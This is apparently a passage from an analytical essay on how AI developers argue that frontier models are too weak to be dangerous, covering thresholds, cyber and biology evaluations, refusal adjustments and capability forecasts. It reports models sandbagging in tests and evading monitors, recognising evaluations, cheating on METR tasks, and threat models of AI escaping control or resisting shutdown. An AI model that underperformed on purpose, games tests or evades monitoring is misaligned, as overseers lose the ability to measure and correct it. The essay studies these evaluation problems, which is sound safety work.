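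A defender of the inability argument can accept all this. A developer can name the attackers it is worried about and set its threshold for the best-equipped of them. It can also leave a safety margin, as *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends. For very weak models, such as GPT-2, the objection makes no practical difference because they don't add anything useful to what any attacker can already do.

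The first premise holds less well for stronger models, because a developer can no longer say that a model below the line cannot contribute to the harm, only that it adds an acceptably small amount of risk. Google DeepMind's wording already leans toward this second claim by referring to additional expected harm. I think the claim is more honest, but tests alone can't settle it, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

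### Dangerous abilities missing from the list

A developer can show that a model is too weak to cause any harm on its list and still miss a harm that isn't listed. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that OpenAI's policy covers only specific, measurable dangers. The requirement that OpenAI be able to measure a capability makes sense for a rule that depends on tests, but it is especially awkward because a danger nobody can measure gets no threshold, however serious. Pachocki has also said that new capabilities may go untested.

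The companies don't agree on which abilities to list either. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society, and it kept other rules against political manipulation. Google DeepMind's policy in December 2025 included harmful manipulation. OpenAI may have been right about persuasion, but "below every threshold" includes a threshold for manipulation at Google DeepMind and not at OpenAI.

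OpenAI partly addresses this with a second list, for abilities that don't meet its five tests but need more research. In 2025 the list included a model's ability to act alone over long periods, to copy itself and resist shutdown, to undermine safeguards, and to sandbag (deliberately underperform on tests). If OpenAI finds that a model can undermine safeguards, for example, and the model is also High or Critical in a tracked area, its safeguards have to withstand that ability. The Hugging Face break-in supports this approach to some extent. Cyberattack was already a tracked area, and OpenAI had warned in its policy that a model able to act alone and escape its sandbox could compromise the company's control of every other risk. OpenAI still failed to prevent the break-in, so a longer list would probably not have helped much in that case.

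METR's template has a better argument for weak models. If a model is worse than those of early 2024 at practically everything, it is probably also worse at whatever nobody thought to list. This argument gets weaker as a model approaches the frontier, and no longer applies once the model reaches it.

### Companies that set their own thresholds

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West object to AI companies deciding how much risk is acceptable. They write mainly about military and other safety-critical uses of AI, but the objection applies to any release. Their model is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only estimate the risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million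 people, comparable to the ordinary risks of life. People could dispute that number more easily than a threshold of "meaningful" assistance when the company that wrote the threshold also decides what is meaningful.

Newman and colleagues make a similar complaint about Google, which in 2025 decided how to define its threshold, whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed it and what to do next. They note that society does not let food and drug companies be the sole judges of their own products. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, the staff responsible for this work. OpenAI denies disbanding the team.

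A company can also change what happens when a model crosses the line. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Its reason was that if a careful company pauses and a less careful competitor takes its place, the pause may not make anyone safer. That is a serious argument, but every company in a close race can make it, and that is when a pledge to pause would matter most.

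The change doesn't make any model more or less capable, so it doesn't directly affect an inability argument, but it does affect the company's incentives. Under a strict pledge, admitting that a model has crossed the line has serious consequences for the company, which gives it a reason to look for a different answer. Under a looser pledge, the company can be frank about the model's abilities with less at stake, but the admission protects the public less.

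Companies sometimes apply their thresholds against their own interests. OpenAI called Astra Critical and accepted delays and extra costs, when it could have claimed that the evidence was unclear. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, also announces that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This should make it harder to hide a bad result, but it does not let the outsiders decide where the thresholds should be.

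California's Senate Bill 53, as METR quotes it, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk, but lets them define the thresholds. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI called for leading developers to agree on common thresholds and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. According to the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, one aim is to keep careful companies from losing business to careless ones. Common thresholds would address the problem that led Anthropic to weaken its pledge. But if developers alone negotiated them, Khlaaf and Myers West's objection would still apply.

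## How a developer shows that a model is below the line

Once a company has set a threshold, it has to show that a particular model falls below it. This is the second premise of the inability argument, and most of the evidence for it is tasks the model failed. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) explains how a developer could argue from such failures that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. This is the template that Feakins and colleagues criticised.

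### From an attacker to a test score

The developer first divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which resemble past attacks, and novel ones. It can list the conventional attacks and test for them, but it can't do this for attacks nobody has thought of. For those, the template relies on monitoring how people use the model after release, revising the safety case if something new turns up, and taking the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues name two ways this could fail. The harm could come faster than the developer can notice and react, and developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. If the weights are open, the developer can't withdraw the model. Monitoring is a safeguard, and a model too weak to do harm shouldn't need one, so strictly speaking this part of the template isn't an inability argument.

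For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example from Goemans and colleagues, a technical person who is not a security expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model would not make this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next attacker up the scale. It has to test at least the easiest risk models, but it may not know which those are because governments keep some methods of attack secret. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities to reduce this problem.

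The paper uses capture-the-flag exercises as proxy tasks, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set tests the ability to find flaws, and another the ability to exploit them. To decide what score would be worrying, the developer measures how well people at each skill level do without the model. Suppose non-experts with a search engine solve 10% of the exercises and apprentices solve 40%. The claim holds if non-experts working with the model solve 25%, but fails if they solve 45%.

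Tests of whether a model is below the line can be misleading. A developer that wants to release its model has an incentive to pick exercises the model is bad at. Separate scores for finding and exploiting security flaws may understate what the model can do when it combines the two. The pass mark may also be wrong if it is based on a study of volunteers, who are less motivated than criminals and work under different constraints.

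Next, the developer decides whether to have people work with the model through a chat window or let the model attempt the exercises by itself as an agent. It may need to do both, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that gets further than the same person would by chatting. The developer then runs the tests, has independent reviewers check for errors, and argues that the results reflect everything the model can do. Goemans and colleagues warn that this last claim may be wrong, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the model underperformed on purpose.

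The template treats each claim as either true or false, though its authors acknowledge that a developer will be more confident in some than in others. Small doubts about each claim add up. The example depends on five claims: the developer has found the easiest risk models, the exercises resemble real attacks, the pass mark is in the right place, the way of running the test suits the attacker, and the testers brought out the model's full ability. If the developer is 90% sure of each, and the claims are independent, it can be only 59% sure of all five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). It would have to be 98% sure of each to be 90% sure of them all. In practice a careless team would probably get several wrong together, so the real figure should be somewhat higher than this calculation gives. A stricter pass mark also helps, because the conclusion can then still hold despite a small mistake in one of the steps.

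### Successes and failures as evidence

A model that breaks into a test system can break into systems of that kind. If a model fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have needed better tools, refused the task, or recognised the test and held back.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has a certain dangerous ability, and that its test would reveal the ability 90% of the time if the model had it. If the model succeeds at the test, it has the ability. If it fails, the chance that it has the ability falls to about 9%. If the test would reveal the ability only 50% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to 33%, and if only 20% of the time, to 44%. The model fails in all three cases, but failing the last test is almost no evidence that it lacks the ability.

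In one of AISI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI said its test results showed only the minimum the model could do, and that the model's real capabilities probably went further.

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems. One flaw let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. But no model could attack a fully protected target or solve the 15 hardest challenges. These failures don't prove that fully protected targets are beyond Astra, because it may have needed more time or a better harness.

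A success is less conclusive if the model cheated. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In June 2026, METR got three incompatible time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on whether it counted cheating as failure, counted it as success, or excluded those attempts.

The way evaluators score cheating can greatly change a model's measured ability. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves four and fails two without cheating, and cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if those four attempts are excluded. Tasks of that length are beyond the model's 50% time horizon under the first method and within it under the other two.

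METR did not consider any of its figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities, according to the biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026). The newsletter points out that nobody has set clear rules for what counts as cheating, and that a model which knows it is in a test may take cheating to be part of the challenge. The cautious choice for an inability argument is to use the highest figure. That may overstate the danger if the model found an answer key, since a real attack won't have one. But getting round the rules of a test can itself take the kind of skill a developer is worried about.

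OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats Sol and its two smaller siblings as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but says that all three are below the policy threshold for High in AI self-improvement. A reliable measurement of how long Sol could work on technical tasks would have been useful evidence for or against that claim, but METR didn't have one.

### Refusals and weak elicitation

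Testers can bring out more of a model's abilities by improving the prompts, giving the model a web browser and other tools, building a better harness, and training the model further on examples of the task. Goemans and colleagues say that the most thorough testers should continue until they know of nothing else likely to produce a large improvement. Less effort is enough if the feared attacker is an amateur. Even a great deal of effort may be too little if the attacker is a state, because the state may have private data, such as a collection of unpublished software flaws, with which it could train the model better than the testers can.

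Refusals are the most obvious reason for a score to be too low. GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology that OpenAI offers only to approved organisations, has exactly the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. OpenAI gave both a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports the results:

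| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Correct answers, with no credit for refusals | 63.3% | 78.3% |

OpenAI treats a score of 80% as a sign that a model may have reached High. Astra scored almost 17 points below that mark, but the same network with fewer refusals scored less than 2 points below it. OpenAI also calculates a score for GPT-Rosalind-6 that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which comes to 85.0%. With this adjustment, GPT-Rosalind-6 passes the mark for High on three of four tests, and OpenAI classifies it as High.

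Evaluators adjust for refusals in different ways. SecureBio, an organisation that independently tests models for biological risk, leaves refused questions out of the calculation. This assumes that the model would do as well on them as on the questions it answered. OpenAI's method assumes that the model would get them all right. This probably overestimates the model, but in an inability argument that is safer than underestimating it.

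Models refuse at very different rates, so their scores need some adjustment before they can be compared. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. If two models knew the same amount about dangerous biology, the one that refused more would get a lower raw score and look less capable.

The settings of a test can also change the result. Infobae reports that in October 2026 OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on a difficult biology test from 61.6% to 59.2%, because SecureBio had run the test with web search on for Astra but not for the comparison models. OpenAI also revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding a misconfiguration. A change of two or three points may decide the result, but only for a model close to a threshold.

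Companies often don't do the most demanding kind of elicitation, which is to train a version of the model to be as good as possible at a dangerous task. A former OpenAI employee argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies underestimate the risk if they don't test such versions. When the essay came out, only OpenAI had committed to doing so, and the essay's author found limited evidence that the company had followed through. One reader who had worked on these tests in 2022 commented that he had warned from the start that they would be worse than useless without such training. That seems too strong, since a test without this training can still show that a model is dangerous, but it is a fair criticism of using such a test to show that a model is safe.

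### Models that hold back

Better prompts and tools may not help if the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. A related problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model needs this awareness to underperform only in tests, though it can also recognise a test and still do its best.

GPT-6 Astra often seems able to recognise when it is being tested. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model was reasoning at high effort, according to the news site Forkast. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, Infobae reports. A model might also recognise a test without giving any sign, so figures like Apollo's may be too low. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists Apollo's work under alignment rather than dangerous capabilities, so the 41.1% doesn't show how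 often GPT-6 Astra recognised a biology or hacking test, or that it did worse on one.

OpenAI found that in tests designed to evade its monitoring, Astra sometimes avoided detection by sandbagging, or strategically underperforming. The software vendor MindStudio describes another test, in which researchers asked Astra to give worse answers and hide that it was doing so, and the monitors rarely noticed. By MindStudio's account, OpenAI also admits that evaluators probably couldn't reliably catch a model that was sandbagging on its own initiative.

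These tests show that Astra can sandbag and that the monitors usually miss it. They don't show that Astra hid a dangerous ability without being asked to. But a developer making an inability argument has to give good reason to think that Astra didn't, and these monitors provide little.

Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this kind of deception. For future models, they recommended further training on correct solutions. Such training is meant to push a model towards good performance regardless of its goals, making it hard for the model to keep underperforming on purpose. This can fail if the examples are poor, or if the model can do the task only by a method the testers didn't think of and so didn't train it to use.

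They also considered sandbagging less relevant to a safety case that covers only misuse. That view is harder to accept now. If a model does badly when a tester asks for help with an attack but well when a criminal asks, the developer will underestimate the danger of misuse, even if the model would not attack anyone on its own.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Researchers can measure what people achieve with a model's help instead of inferring danger from its answers. In the laboratory trial described earlier, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

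So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The percentages correspond to about four people in the AI group and five in the other. If ten people in the AI group had finished, the difference would still not have been statistically significant on a standard test. A rough calculation suggests that even if the models had doubled the novices' chance of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected it less than a third of the time.

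The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. If the models had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to 30%, the difference would almost certainly have shown up. So it is reasonable to conclude that models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, at least under these conditions, but not that they gave no help.

The result is even weaker evidence about later models. When a model fails at something, a weaker one will probably fail too, but a stronger one may succeed. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. Trials of this kind are also too slow for a normal release. Hong and colleagues published in 2026 on models from mid-2025, while SecureBio had 18 days from first getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra to deliver its final report. A developer can use a laboratory trial to check its assumptions about how much test scores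 matter in practice, but it will usually have to decide about a new model without one.

### Four sets of biology tests on one model

Several groups tested GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities in biology before its release in November 2026, and reached different conclusions.

| Tester | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own tests for the High and Critical levels | Slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on the first, slightly better on the second |
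| Sequitur Research | Weeks of simulated laboratory work without human help | Large improvements |
| SecureBio | Knowledge of biology, and longer tasks for an agent | Better than GPT-6 Astra on some tests and worse on others |
| Two experts in pandemic science | Ideas for new biological threats | Weak |

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no clear jump in capability from earlier models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra and almost three times the experts' 21.6%. It also improved a little on a test about human pathogens, but did worse on molecular biology and on highly specialised questions. In another test, agents had to reproduce published AI tools for biology from the scientific papers about them. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards achieved between 77.9% and 106.6%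 of the published results, depending on the task.

Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of the other two outside tests. Sequitur asked the model to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and to design checks on the results. The model had to plan the experiment, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, without guidance once it had started. The simulated laboratory was advanced and well equipped, so a high score wouldn't show that the model could do the same work in a garage.

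OpenAI asked the two experts to test whether the model would give them sensitive, unpublished information about biological threats. The experts reported that it "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". In particular, the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. OpenAI has not published the details, because they could be dangerous.

These results may be compatible, because a model can get better at carrying out laboratory work without getting better at thinking of new weapons. Astra may instead have recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed, which would explain why it seemed to improve in one area and decline in others. The published results can't rule this out, but deliberate underperformance isn't needed to explain them, since mixed changes are common when a company trains a model for many purposes at once.

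A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for biology either by helping experts with a new threat or by producing a threat without human help. The two experts' verdict is relevant mostly to the first route, and Sequitur's test mostly to the second. For the inability argument, these results should not be averaged, because weakness on one route does not offset strength on the other.

The verdict on the first route is also weaker evidence than it sounds. OpenAI told the experts to use minimal, open-ended prompts, to imitate someone without specialised knowledge at an early stage of looking for dangerous ideas. That is a sensible test of what an amateur might find, but the Critical level is about experts, who might get much more out of the model by asking it detailed questions.

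On the second route, OpenAI has not yet determined what score on Sequitur's test would indicate a concerning level of help. So even an accurate result could show that the model had improved, but not whether it was below the line. OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that reaches Critical in biology, which suggests that it doesn't expect to be able to rely on its models' inability in that field for long.

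### Tests that models have outgrown

To show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, a developer needs a test that the model fails, and such tests become harder to find as models improve. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GPT-6 Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

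The new test can at least show differences between later models, whereas GPT-6 Astra had already reached the maximum score on the old one. Infobae reports that on the new test, which is based on flaws in V8 and Chrome from June to August 2026, GPT-6 Astra ran code of its choice in 31.5% of attempts, GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5% and GPT-6.2 Astra in 53.5%. But these results can't support an inability argument, because a model that takes over a browser in about half its attempts can do the task.

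When a developer runs out of tests that a model fails, it can build harder ones, stop claiming that the model lacks the ability, or ask people for their judgment. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored so high on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability that those tests could no longer show that it was below the relevant threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff to conclude that it was. None of the 16 participants believed that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

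The survey of 16 employees is useful evidence because people who use a model every day see it fail at messy, open-ended work that no benchmark includes, and they know what an entry-level researcher does. But the group is small and has an interest in the company's success, and outsiders can't repeat the survey. The survey also has no score that rises gradually towards a limit, so staff could agree that each model falls short of replacing a colleague until the release of one that can, and the developer would have no warning.

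OpenAI was in a somewhat better position when it placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity. The model had also saturated one of OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI was using the results to show that the model was dangerous, and a perfect score doesn't prevent that.

### How much better testing can do

Defenders of inability arguments can reply that most of these problems have known remedies. Developers can test versions that don't refuse, work hard to draw out the model's full abilities, and let outsiders check the results. OpenAI did much of this with GPT-6.2 Astra. It gave SecureBio a version without biological safeguards, and SecureBio kept control of its own methods. Engadget reports that AISI also tested models without the protections against cyberattacks that OpenAI builds into the public versions.

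Testing a version that doesn't refuse removes a large and well-understood error. Fewer refusals alone made a difference of 15 points for GPT-Rosalind-6. Outside testers can also find faults the company has missed. SecureBio tested whether an agent would help to get round the screening of DNA orders, and found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the external filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests. Earlier models had refused all of them under the same conditions. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new version before release that refused every request. The fault was in the model's safeguards rather than in an estimate of its abilities.

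Other errors are harder to remove. A version trained not to refuse may still detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging. The best remedy that Goemans and colleagues offer is to train the model on correct solutions, but this works only as well as the solutions the testers can supply. Outside testers with 18 days can't run a laboratory trial, and they can't judge whether a score is below the line if nobody has set the line. They also depend on the developer for access, and SecureBio received updated versions of the model only a week before its final report was due.

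How much these errors matter depends on how far the model is from the threshold. If a version without refusals, with good tools and some special training, still does worse than an untrained person, an error of 15 or 20 points won't change the conclusion. Good testing can strongly support the second premise for such a model. GPT-6.2 Astra is not such a model in biology. It far outscores experts on virology questions, its testers disagree about how much it has improved, and the test closest to the feared harm has no pass mark. Better elicitation would make those scores more accurate, but OpenAI would still have to decide what score on Sequitur's test is too high.

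## How long a model stays below the line after release

A test result describes a model on the day of the test, but people may use the model for months or years afterward. The third premise of the inability argument is that the model stays below the danger threshold all that time. The obvious objection is that it may not stay below the threshold long enough for this to matter much. The model can reach the threshold because its capability increases or because the threshold drops.

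### What makes a released model more capable

Users can learn to get more out of a model after its release, even if its weights stay the same. The simplest way is to let the model work for longer. AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated cyberattack. Its performance was still improving at that limit, and AISI expects further gains with more tokens. Some models benefit less. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, 32 million tokens per task and saw only modest gains after the first 5 million.

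A better harness can greatly increase what a model can do. In METR's own harness, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. In OpenAI's Codex harness, METR's preliminary estimate was less than an hour. The comparison is rough because METR couldn't use exactly the same tasks for both. But a tester with only the Codex harness would have underestimated the model's time horizon by a factor of nearly three, and users with a better harness could have reached the longer time horizon after release.

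Further training also makes a model more capable. A later version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, that difference could be chance. But the later version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Anthropic did this training itself. Users of a hosted model can do little or no training, while anyone with open weights can do as much as they can afford.

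### What moves the danger threshold

Better defences raise the threshold at which a model becomes dangerous. If companies fix known flaws within hours and take unmaintained systems off the internet, an attacker needs a more capable model to get in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommended both measures in December 2026. In biology, Greenblatt argues in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* that much stricter screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs make weapons, but he doesn't think it would be enough against models that can help with advanced weapons research.

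Defences work only where people adopt them. An NCSC official thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly finds. The capability a model needs to break into at least one company depends on the worst-defended companies, so good advice to the others doesn't raise it.

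New tools and new knowledge lower the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous. Greenblatt expects the biological risk from a given level of AI to grow as scientists design more dangerous viruses and the designs become public. An attacker can also combine models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who splits a harmful task into harmless-looking questions and puts them to a strong hosted model. A weaker model without safeguards could then do the parts that the strong one refuses. A developer can't foresee this risk by testing its own model alone.

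### Counting the months

A simple formula puts these factors together. Let C be the model's measured capability and T the danger threshold, both on the same scale. Let g be a factor for abilities that the testers missed or that users will add soon after release, and let d be the number of months in which capability doubles. After *m* months, capability is g × C × 2^(m/d). The window closes when this equals T, so:

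months left = d × log2(T / (g × C))

For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. METR first measured its 50% time horizon at 137 minutes, then re-measured it at 214 minutes in January 2026. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes. With g = 1, this threshold (T) is 11.2 times GPT-5's re-measured horizon (C), or about three and a half doublings.

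| Doubling time | Months left if g = 1 | Months left if g = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 14 | 7.6 |
| 7 months | 24 | 13 |

METR has found a doubling time of seven months over the longer run and four months more recently. At the faster rate, the window closes in October 2026, or in late March if the testers underestimated the model by a factor of three. The harness comparison above shows that an error that large is quite possible.

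Because the formula uses a logarithm, even a large error in the threshold changes the answer only moderately. At the faster rate, the window is four months longer if T is really 80 hours and four months shorter if it is 20. Measurement error has a similar effect. METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 75 to 350 minutes, which by itself would put the end of the window anywhere from 11 to 20 months away.

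The doubling time is harder to estimate. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A developer relying on the November figure would have had to cut its window by about 40% three months later.

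The threshold can also move. If better defences doubled T every year while capability doubled every four months, GPT-5's window with g = 1 would last about 21 months instead of 14. Defences would have to improve as fast as the models to keep the window open indefinitely.

### One frozen model and a line of new ones

The doubling times come from comparing successive models, and a frozen set of weights doesn't improve at that rate. The formula therefore underestimates how long any single model stays below the line. GPT-5, as OpenAI released it, would reach the threshold only if users could make it about 11 times more capable, or if the threshold fell. A defender of the inability argument can fairly reply that a model released below the line may stay there.

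The formula fits better when a company keeps upgrading a product and makes the same safety argument for each version. It then estimates how soon the company will need a different argument. That is usually what matters in practice, because few companies want to keep selling a year-old model.

A time horizon is also only a proxy for danger. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's results on a set of tasks. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that such tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while much real work depends on other people and has no agreed measure of success. The tasks are mostly software work, so the horizon is weak evidence of whether a model could help with a biological weapon. Nobody has shown that models become able to cause a catastrophe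 at a horizon of 40 hours, or of any other length.

### METR's forecast for GPT-5 and its successors

METR's 2025 assessment of GPT-5 is the best-known attempt to assess further development as well as the model itself. METR considered two ways AI might escape human control. In the first, AI speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise makes capabilities grow very rapidly. In the second, a model gets the resources to run independently of people and avoids shutdown. METR concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to lead to either.

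METR defined "incremental" as an improvement no greater than the one from o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, to GPT-5. This defined the window by capability, so it didn't show how many months the window would last. METR acknowledged that the definition was somewhat circular, and three months later it used a fixed period of six months in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

For that report, METR drew many random samples from its data and calculated a growth rate for OpenAI's models from each. It projected each rate forward, allowing that OpenAI might have had an equally good model internally for 60 days. It took the 97.5th percentile of these projections as its worst case, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most other ways of doing the calculation would give less than 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was below what a model would need to cause a catastrophe by either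 route.

METR gave three reasons for thinking that 20 hours was still too low. A model with a 20-hour horizon would fail at least half the time at tasks like rebuilding an old video game from its behaviour, and its horizon at 80% reliability would be about four times shorter. Agents also did worse in real settings than on benchmarks, and some that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Finally, a tenfold speed-up would need almost complete automation, because people can't work ten times faster if checking a model's code takes more than a tenth of the time they would need to write it themselves.

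Part of the case relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared every technique known to improve the model drastically, which METR did not verify. METR also warned that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend. It wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that extending the approach to rapidly improving models would take considerable work.

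Later measurements were near or above the worst case. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, though Lee notes that METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring. METR's forecast was for OpenAI's models, so an Anthropic model doesn't strictly refute it. But as a limit on the whole industry, the forecast would have been wrong within about five months.

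METR's conclusion about danger held up better than its numbers. METR claimed in a heavily redacted November 2026 study that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Doubling would be a large speedup, but far less than a tenfold one.

METR also considered its measurements at 16 hours and above unreliable, because only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite were that long. Cheating left it with no usable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. With a danger threshold of 40 hours and a doubling time of four months, a developer using this suite would stop getting reliable measurements of its model about five months before the model became dangerous.

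*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's attempt to fix this by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that capabilities on some tasks were still improving exponentially, but that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful. If being dangerous takes the kind of judgment needed to design a useful evaluation, a released model may stay below the line for longer than the time horizons suggest.

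### From no successes to twelve out of twelve

Cybersecurity provides more direct evidence of how short the time below the line can be. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in the summer, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in all 11 attempts it finished; an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded in all 12 of its attempts.

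The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the standard Windows protections. The network had automated defences, but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. It was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error let the models reach, at the start, internal systems that AISI had meant to protect. The results don't show that either model could break into a well-defended company from outside.

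These caveats matter less for the speed of improvement. A developer that had used Zero Energy in July to argue that its models couldn't compromise such a network would have had to drop that argument in September. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, from the Romanian outlet cursdeguvernare.ro, reports that AISI had raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026 and that progress was still faster than forecast. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as seeing no evidence that the acceleration would slow down.

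A single pass-or-fail test can make progress look more sudden than it is. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows a more gradual improvement between the same two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Success on Irregular's hard challenges, which use real software and hardware, still more than doubled in one generation, from 17% to 39%.

Test results also depend on the compute budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while AISI's February estimate of cyber progress had used a limit of 2.5 million tokens. With that limit, a tester would almost certainly have recorded only failures and missed an ability that anyone who could get round the safeguards could bring out for a few hundred dollars.

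OpenAI's own ratings rose almost as fast. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model OpenAI had evaluated was meaningfully below High for cybersecurity. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High for the first time, as a precaution, according to its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. On 1 September, it placed Astra at Critical. The rise from below High to Critical took about thirteen months, about seven of them between High and Critical.

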